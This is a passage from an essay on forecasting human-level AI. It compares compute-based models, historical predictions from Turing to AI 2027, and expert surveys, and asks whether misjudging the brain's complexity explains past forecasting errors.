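In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach to include the effect of AI on AI research. In his model, AI systems gradually take over the tasks that people do. As they become useful, companies invest more and the systems help improve chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up before AI can do all of those tasks.

Davidson estimated that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. He thought systems would need about 100 times as much effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000 times as much to reach 100%. With its standard settings, his model predicted full automation in about 2040. Alexander gives the model's median as 2043, ten years earlier than the median he gives for Cotra's model.

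In early 2025 Crox updated the model with two changes:

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research in 2024 | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

He then allowed for growth to slow as training became more expensive, and considered several scenarios. His overall estimate was about 2030, with 2035 in the conservative case and the end of 2026 in the aggressive one. The aggressive date is almost certainly too early.

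Alexander attributes the move to 2030 to the better growth figures, but those figures alone move the forecast only to 2034. The other four years depend on the claim about 2024, which Crox admits is hard to base on data. He thought the true figure was between 1% and 10%. The model works forwards from this figure, so if automation is already at 2.5%, full automation should take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's estimate.

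This change also makes the brain largely irrelevant to the forecast. Crox started from what AI systems could already do and asked how much more computation they would need to do the remaining tasks, whereas Cotra asked how far AI was from a biological quantity. Crox's answer could still be wrong, especially if the last tasks are much harder than the earlier ones, but a new discovery about dendrites or glia would not directly change it.

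### How far an error about the brain moves the date

Suppose that the brain turns out to be more complex than forecasters assumed, so that training takes 1,000 times as much computation. If effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, the delay is:

log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly growth)

At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, this is about three years, and at 3.6-fold it is about five. Because effective compute has been growing exponentially, an error that seems enormous to a neuroscientist can shift the forecast date by only a few years.

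The delay could be up to twice as long if the error is in the brain's FLOP/s. In Cotra's neural network anchors, a brain that does more computation needs a network with more parameters, and a network with more parameters needs more training examples. She estimated that multiplying the model's FLOP/s by 10 multiplies the training compute by about 100. A brain that is 1,000 times as costly to match would then need up to a million times as much training compute:

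| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if training takes 1,000 times as much | Delay if it takes a million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3.6-fold | 5 years | 11 years |
| 2.5-fold | 8 years | 15 years |
| None | Indefinite | Indefinite |

Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than a million times his central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By the same reasoning, if that estimate were a million times too low, the training compute could increase by a factor of up to 10¹², and the date could be delayed by about 12 years at the fastest rate in the table or 30 at the slowest.

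The last row of the table matters most for the argument from complexity, because growth can't continue at recent rates indefinitely. Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion within five years, and soon afterwards exceed 1% of US GDP, the limit Cotra assumed. Electricity and chips are also limited. Epoch AI estimates that data centres spread across the United States could power a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and that chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. If the largest runs grow 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, they will reach 3 × 10²⁹ in 2030 and the limit on chips about a year later.

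Better algorithms could continue to raise effective compute after that. If they alone raised it threefold a year, making up for a thousandfold error would take a little over six years. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a halt in its growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

An error about the brain therefore matters most if it means that human-level AI needs more computation than developers can reach before growth slows. If 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is enough, the recent trend reaches it in about 2031, roughly when chips and money become serious constraints. If the true figure is 1,000 times higher, growth slows three years before the trend would have reached it, and the remaining increase could take decades.

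## Past predictions compared with what happened

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra explained how they reached their dates, but most people who forecast AI's progress have given a date without explaining it. Many of those dates have now passed. If the argument from complexity is right, most of them should have been too early because the forecasters misjudged the brain.

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources and found that people often overstate them when repeating them. The table stays close to the original wording.

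| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | In about fifty years, a computer will fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation | Too early by 14 to 25 years |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Too early by 30 years |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | Too early |
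| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will take over the hardest problems of science in 1978 | Too early |
| Hubert Dreyfus | 1965 | Chess programs lack a human skill that strong play depends on | Wrong about chess |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Too early |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Too early, but Minsky denied saying it |
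| Piet Hut | 1997 | Computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | Too late by about 80 years |
| Contestants in a forecasting competition | 2021 | The best score on the MATH benchmark will be 52% in mid-2025 | Too late by three years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | AI has a 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or 8.6% chance (experts) of a mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
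| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too early |

### Turing's two forecasts

Turing made his forecast in the paper that introduced the Turing test. No program met his standard by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges, but it posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so the judges could excuse its odd answers. GPT-4.5 passed much more convincingly in 2025. Turing was therefore off by 14 to 25 years, depending on which program counts, which is a modest error for a forecast made half a century ahead.

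Turing expected the program to need about 10⁹ bits of memory, or 125 megabytes. Home computers had roughly that much by 2000, so he was right about the available hardware, but he probably underestimated how much memory the task needed. In the 2025 experiment, judges also took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human slightly more than half the time. That model has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller model might pass too, so the requirement could be lower.

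In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, a colleague asked Turing how long it would be before a machine stood a chance of passing his test with no questions barred. He answered at least a hundred years. A machine may pass sooner than that, although his forecast for an easier version of the test was too early.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon had delivered the paper as a talk in November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. None of these four forecasts had clearly come true by then, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

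In the same talk, Simon and Newell also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem the human mind has tackled (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). They gave no year, so nobody can say when the forecast failed. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found this to be a common problem with forecasts that look ten or more years ahead.

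Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. This reading seems too generous, because comparative advantage concerns which jobs it is economical to give to machines, and people can have it even in work that machines do better. Simon distinguished what machines would be technically able to do from what they would be used for, and his technical claim covered all human work.

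I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, repeatedly changed his predicted date for human-level AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than his central estimate from 1959.

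Minsky's 1967 forecast is genuine, and its deadline of one generation passed in the 1990s if a generation lasts 25 to 30 years. His best-known forecast is much more doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine's reporter, Brad Darrach, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. Minsky immediately denied the quote and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon unaided for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Researchers who had spent time with Darrach said that he had invented other quotes.

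### How common early optimism was

Muehlhauser concludes that some, but not all, founders of AI thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He places peak excitement between 1956 and 1973. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write one.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the Dartmouth workshop and was probably more famous than Simon or Minsky. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 discussion, John McCarthy and Minsky argued that progress would be faster, but did not persuade John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs. Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, and Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect.

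The only survey from the period, Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, supports this picture. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group expected it after 2022, so their prediction can't yet be called too early. However, the poll came late in the boom, and a similar one in 1960 might have given earlier dates.

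Muehlhauser also asks whether he would have believed the early forecasts. He thinks he might have if he had spent less than 15 hours on the question and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is a guess made in hindsight.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI. He reported in 1973 that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He saw value in using computers for practical automation and for studying the nervous system, but much less in building general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two.

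His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at each step and looks ten steps ahead, there are 30¹⁰, or about 600 trillion, possible sequences. Programs that solved small, simplified problems therefore failed on realistic ones unless people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject.

The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. American funding also fell around that time, partly because a new law required the military's research agency to fund only work with a direct military purpose. Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because companies and governments were paying for practical applications.

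Lighthill gave no date in his 1973 report, so it can't be scored like the other forecasts. He was right that the methods of that time would not lead to general intelligence. Later programs dealt with the combinatorial explosion by learning which options to ignore, a solution few people expected in 1973.

The disappointment made researchers more careful. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and Muehlhauser finds little sign that researchers expected these programs to lead to human-level AI soon. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn against promising too much.

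### Ninety-five forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) published the first systematic study, in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year, taking the middle of any range.

Two popular theories about when people predict human-level AI have been tested against past forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data don't support this, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract attention and funding but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check. The data gave some support to this theory, since 34% of the forecasts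 labelled as expert, and 39% of the rest, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

Their most quoted finding was that experts' forecasts looked the same as everyone else's. This was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or argument. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

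| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, but the people most committed to AGI or to thinking about the future seem to expect it soonest. It is unclear from the data whether their knowledge led them to this view or they chose their work because they already held it.

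The collection also over-represents some kinds of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 forecasts by individuals came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A survey counted as a single forecast, so Michie's survey of 67 computer scientists had the same weight as one person's prediction. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five famous predictions in detail and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than unaided judgement.

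### Tasks that machines did sooner than expected

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a critique of AI for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that good chess players notice which part of the board matters before they start working through moves, whereas programs could only work through moves, and there would be too many to search. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. He replied that he had only been describing the programs of the time. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, without the skill Dreyfus had described.

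Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a digital computer could never do something when he meant that a computer programmed with those methods could never do it. As he predicted, those methods did not produce general intelligence, but he was wrong to expect their limits to be decisive in chess.

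People expected Go to be much harder for computers than chess, because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who plays Go, told the New York Times in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten more years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

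More recent errors are easier to measure, because forecasters now predict scores on fixed tests. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt sponsored a competition to forecast future scores. The contestants expected 12.7% by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much, but in June 2022, less than a year after the forecasts, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for mid-2025.

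In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist expected 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but bad luck is not a good explanation here because the superforecasters' median date was also ten years too late.

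Experts also underestimated progress in programming. Their median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming competitions, was 14%, but the best score was 33%. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence concludes that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares when AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do various tasks with when machines first did them. Their forecasts were too late mainly for language and code, and too early for some tasks that involve handling real or simulated objects. They expected a program that could write simple sorting algorithms in 2026, but one appeared in 2021. They also expected machines to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but neither had happened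 when the article appeared in 2023.

### Forecasts for 2025

Some people in the AI industry made bold claims about 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Musk's forecast "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, and lost. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, so succeeding would not have meant human-level AI. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. None did in 2025, but one miss is weak evidence against a 60% forecast.

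A larger group did considerably better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of the year. Most of the forecasters were interested in AI safety and fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
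| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

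The forecasters' largest error was on revenue, and the survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of it. Of their five forecasts of test scores, two were too low, one was too high and two were about right. The one that was too high, 88% on SWE-bench Verified, may have missed mainly because of flaws in the test. In 2026 OpenAI reported that about a sixth of the test's problems have faulty checks that reject correct answers, which would have made 88% very hard to reach.

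The most detailed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that speed, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

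OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, compared with a forecast of June. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, below the forecast of 85%. Most of the scenario's predictions about what AI agents would be like were correct, including that they would be impressive but unreliable.

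The 65% figure is not very precise. It gives each category of prediction equal weight, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, mainly because nearly half of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as expected. Progress on METR's time horizons was either slightly faster than predicted or only two-thirds as fast, depending on whether it is measured against AI Futures Project's original model or its published graph, which contained an error. AI Futures Project also says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so the scenario started from too high a level. It later revised its overall estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 put it at 70–90%.

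Even at 65% of the predicted speed, *AI 2027* was far closer than the early forecasts. Chess took 40 years instead of the ten Simon and Newell had expected, a quarter of the speed they predicted. But *AI 2027* has been tested over only months, and its most important claims concern what happens after AI takes over programming. Kokotajlo has a longer record, because in 2021 he described what he expected of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes him as right about nearly everything, although its author helped write *AI 2027*. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

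Other short-term forecasts are still unresolved. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this a probability of about 6%. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does not grade Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AGI by 2027 because its date has not passed.

### Testing the pattern

Forecasts of human-level AI have mostly been too early. This is partly because human-level AI has not arrived, so forecasts of it can be shown to be too early but not too late. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 forecasts whose dates had passed without human-level AI arriving. Recent forecasts of when AI would pass particular tests, however, have often been too late.

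In 2006, 123 people at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop answered a poll on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. If human-level AI arrives before 2056, about four-fifths of the group will have predicted too late a date or wrongly ruled it out. Only 5% expected it within ten years, so the typical view by then was very different from Simon's.

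Good's and Simon's forecast dates for human-level AI, 1978 and 1980, were at least 46 years too early. These errors are good evidence against the methods the two men used, but weaker evidence about forecasters in general, because people remember bold failures and forget forecasts like Shannon's.

Forecasts of particular tests are a fairer measure of bias because they can turn out to be too early or too late. Since 2021, forecasts about mathematics and programming have mostly been too late, some by a very wide margin. However, Simon and Newell's chess forecast was also about a single task, and it was 30 years too early. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Selective memory also affects which forecasts people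 discuss, since they retell a jump from 6.9% to 50% much more often than a forecast of 40% when the result is 41%.

The predictions that gave dates too late seem to belong to a particular period and kind of task. Developers were spending far more on training, and they could automatically check answers to mathematics and programming problems. Shannon warned in 1963 that people's forecasts are too cautious because they extend trends in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. By 2025, forecasters had several years of rapid progress to extrapolate from, and most of their errors were smaller.

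Forecasters who expected AI to pass a test later than it did are not necessarily wrong in the same direction about human-level AI, because a test covers only some of what people can do. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the essence of intelligence. Machines have since mastered chess, Go and Olympiad mathematics, but they still can't do everything people do. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree mainly about what high scores imply for human-level AI, and more accurate forecasts of scores won't settle that.

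### Whether misjudging the brain caused the errors

According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the founders of AI knew that nobody understood how people think, but expected to solve this within a few years. They misjudged which abilities are hard because they went by how much effort each takes people, so chess and logic seemed harder than seeing and understanding speech. This supports Mitchell's view that forecasters have underestimated the complexity of intelligence, but the mistake had little to do with dendrites or glia.

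They also didn't know how much computing power the brain has. In 1961 Minsky said he doubted, but could not rule out, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 did about 12,000 FLOP/s, some 80 billion times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Good made a similar mistake in 1962 when he reasoned that humans had taken only a million of evolution's billions of years, so the main problem was to build a machine with the potential of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with Newton's only slightly more than that. If either man had known that a brain might do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, he would have had a strong reason to expect a much longer wait, since no computer was that fast until 2008.

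Shannon's prediction shows that the argument from complexity could produce good forecasts at the time. He pointed out that a computer can imitate a brain only if someone can describe the brain exactly, and that nobody knew its wiring or even how its parts worked. He therefore expected no spectacular results from simulated neurons within a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough, and he was right. Artificial neural networks later succeeded without the breakthrough he thought they would need.

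Most later forecasters allowed for the size of the brain. All three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, as Moravec did, though they could still be wrong about the software. Markram, who was trying to copy the brain, is the clearest recent case of someone who misjudged its biology.

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake of assuming that machines would need abilities they could not get. Dreyfus was right about how people play chess, but a machine could win by another method. Training gave AlphaGo something much like a Go player's sense of which moves are promising, decades before Hut thought likely. The 2006 poll suggests that some doubts about AI had sources other than doubts about neuroscience. In that poll, 41% of respondents thought machines would never simulate all of human intelligence,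 but only 14% thought people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

The recent errors had little to do with the brain. Cotra expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they did, and the contestants who forecast scores on the MATH benchmark underestimated what larger models and better training would achieve within a year.

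## Expert surveys and present forecasts

In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, the median answer was that computers would reach adult human intelligence within 50 years, which proved too early. Later surveys have polled many more people, and the dates they forecast depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to say when there would be a 50% chance of machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a lower standard than human-level AI. The median of the 170 replies was 2040. The mean was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and some chose very late ones.

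The median also depended on who replied. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the AGI group was the most eager to take part.

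AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to everyone who had published at major AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which covered two conferences. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times, and in 2023 it expanded the coverage to six conferences and journals. The table gives the respondents' combined forecast of the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

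| Asked in | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. It resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to mean much.

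*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that the forecast date then came forward by 13 years in one year. The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The latest round brought the date forward by another five years. AI Impacts ran this round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

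The analysts calculate these years by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, which are three pairs of a year and a probability, and then combining the curves. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgement. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the individual dates, so a difference of a few years between their result and AI Impacts' may come from the method.

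### Tasks and occupations

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in the latest survey it was 56 years later.

AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the date for full automation of labour is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts tells both groups to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

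The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents estimate dates for several specific jobs, and name one they expect to be among the last automated, before they give a date for all occupations. This makes them think about hard cases, whereas "every task" may bring to mind the short, well-defined tasks on which researchers usually test AI. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear.

A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Respondents who are asked how likely an event is by a given year usually give answers that imply later dates than respondents who are asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. All these forecasts are inconsistent with one another, so they seem to be rough impressions that depend partly on the question. Quoting 2042 without 2098 makes AI researchers seem much more certain than they are.

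### Neuroscientists on copying a brain

*What Are Memories Made Of?* (Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2025) is the main survey of neuroscientists on brain emulation. About 70% of its 312 respondents agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. They agreed much less about which physical details of a synapse matter. The median respondent put the chance of emulating a brain from a well-preserved specimen at about 40%.

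The median dates for the first emulation were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a person. Asimov Press' essay on brain emulation describes human emulation as likely sooner, within the next few decades.

Neuroscientists expect an emulation of a worm slightly later than AI researchers expect machines that do every task better than people. Both groups could be right, because copying a brain and building human-level AI are different problems.

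### Whether surveys ask about the brain's complexity

None of these surveys included a question about whether the brain's complexity is a reason to expect human-level AI later. Michie asked what brain studies might contribute to machine intelligence, but did not connect the answers to dates. In the 2006 Dartmouth poll, 21% of those who answered said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. The organisers did not ask whether AI would require that understanding first.

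Müller and Bostrom came closest. They asked which kinds of research would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several:

- Cognitive science: 48%
- Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience: 42%
- Artificial neural networks: 40%
- Methods that nobody yet knows: 33%
- Brain emulation: 29%

None of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors chose brain emulation, compared with 46% of the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. A correlation should have appeared if respondents who thought AI needed neuroscience had also expected AI to take a long time. But the survey was small and predated most of the progress in deep learning.

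A more recent poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, asked about missing ideas in general. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% of respondents must therefore belong to both the 52% and the 66%, so some researchers who think a fundamental breakthrough is needed still do not expect a long wait.

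### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts are for quite different events. The table combines the Metaculus medians and two dates from individuals with dates from the Cybernews poll, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

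| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | A system that passes four tests, including a Turing test | September 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | 2028 or 2029 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, as well as a well-trained person | Median answer between 2029 and 2031 |
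| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AI as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task | Median of about 2030 |
| Metaculus, harder question | A system that passes four harder tests, one of them with a robot | November 2030 |
| Scott Alexander | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median of 2034 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person | About 2035 |
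| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Both Metaculus medians moved earlier by decades between 2020 and 2023 and have changed much less since. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when his group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and he moved it to about 2030 later that year as progress fell behind the scenario.

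Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, has instead shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, citing progress with AI agents as one reason. He also says that AI still doesn't keep learning from experience, loses track of information over long tasks, and makes basic mistakes in reasoning. These gaps concern how AI learns and performs, rather than the biology of neurons.

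Other company heads use looser definitions. R&D World quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the company is 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. He expects that within a couple of years AGI will handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer, though its abilities will still be uneven. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says AGI already exists, but by AGI he means an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He says there is zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

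### The panel's conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are the latest in the table and the easiest to misquote. It surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first appears.

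The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if it does. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which works out to 60% without the assumption. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

Another of the panel's results is hard to reconcile with this. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel in 2025, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. Yet the later answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. One reader argues that the institute misreported the 2025 result. The first figure is also an average while the second combines medians,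 but differences in wording may again account for much of the gap.

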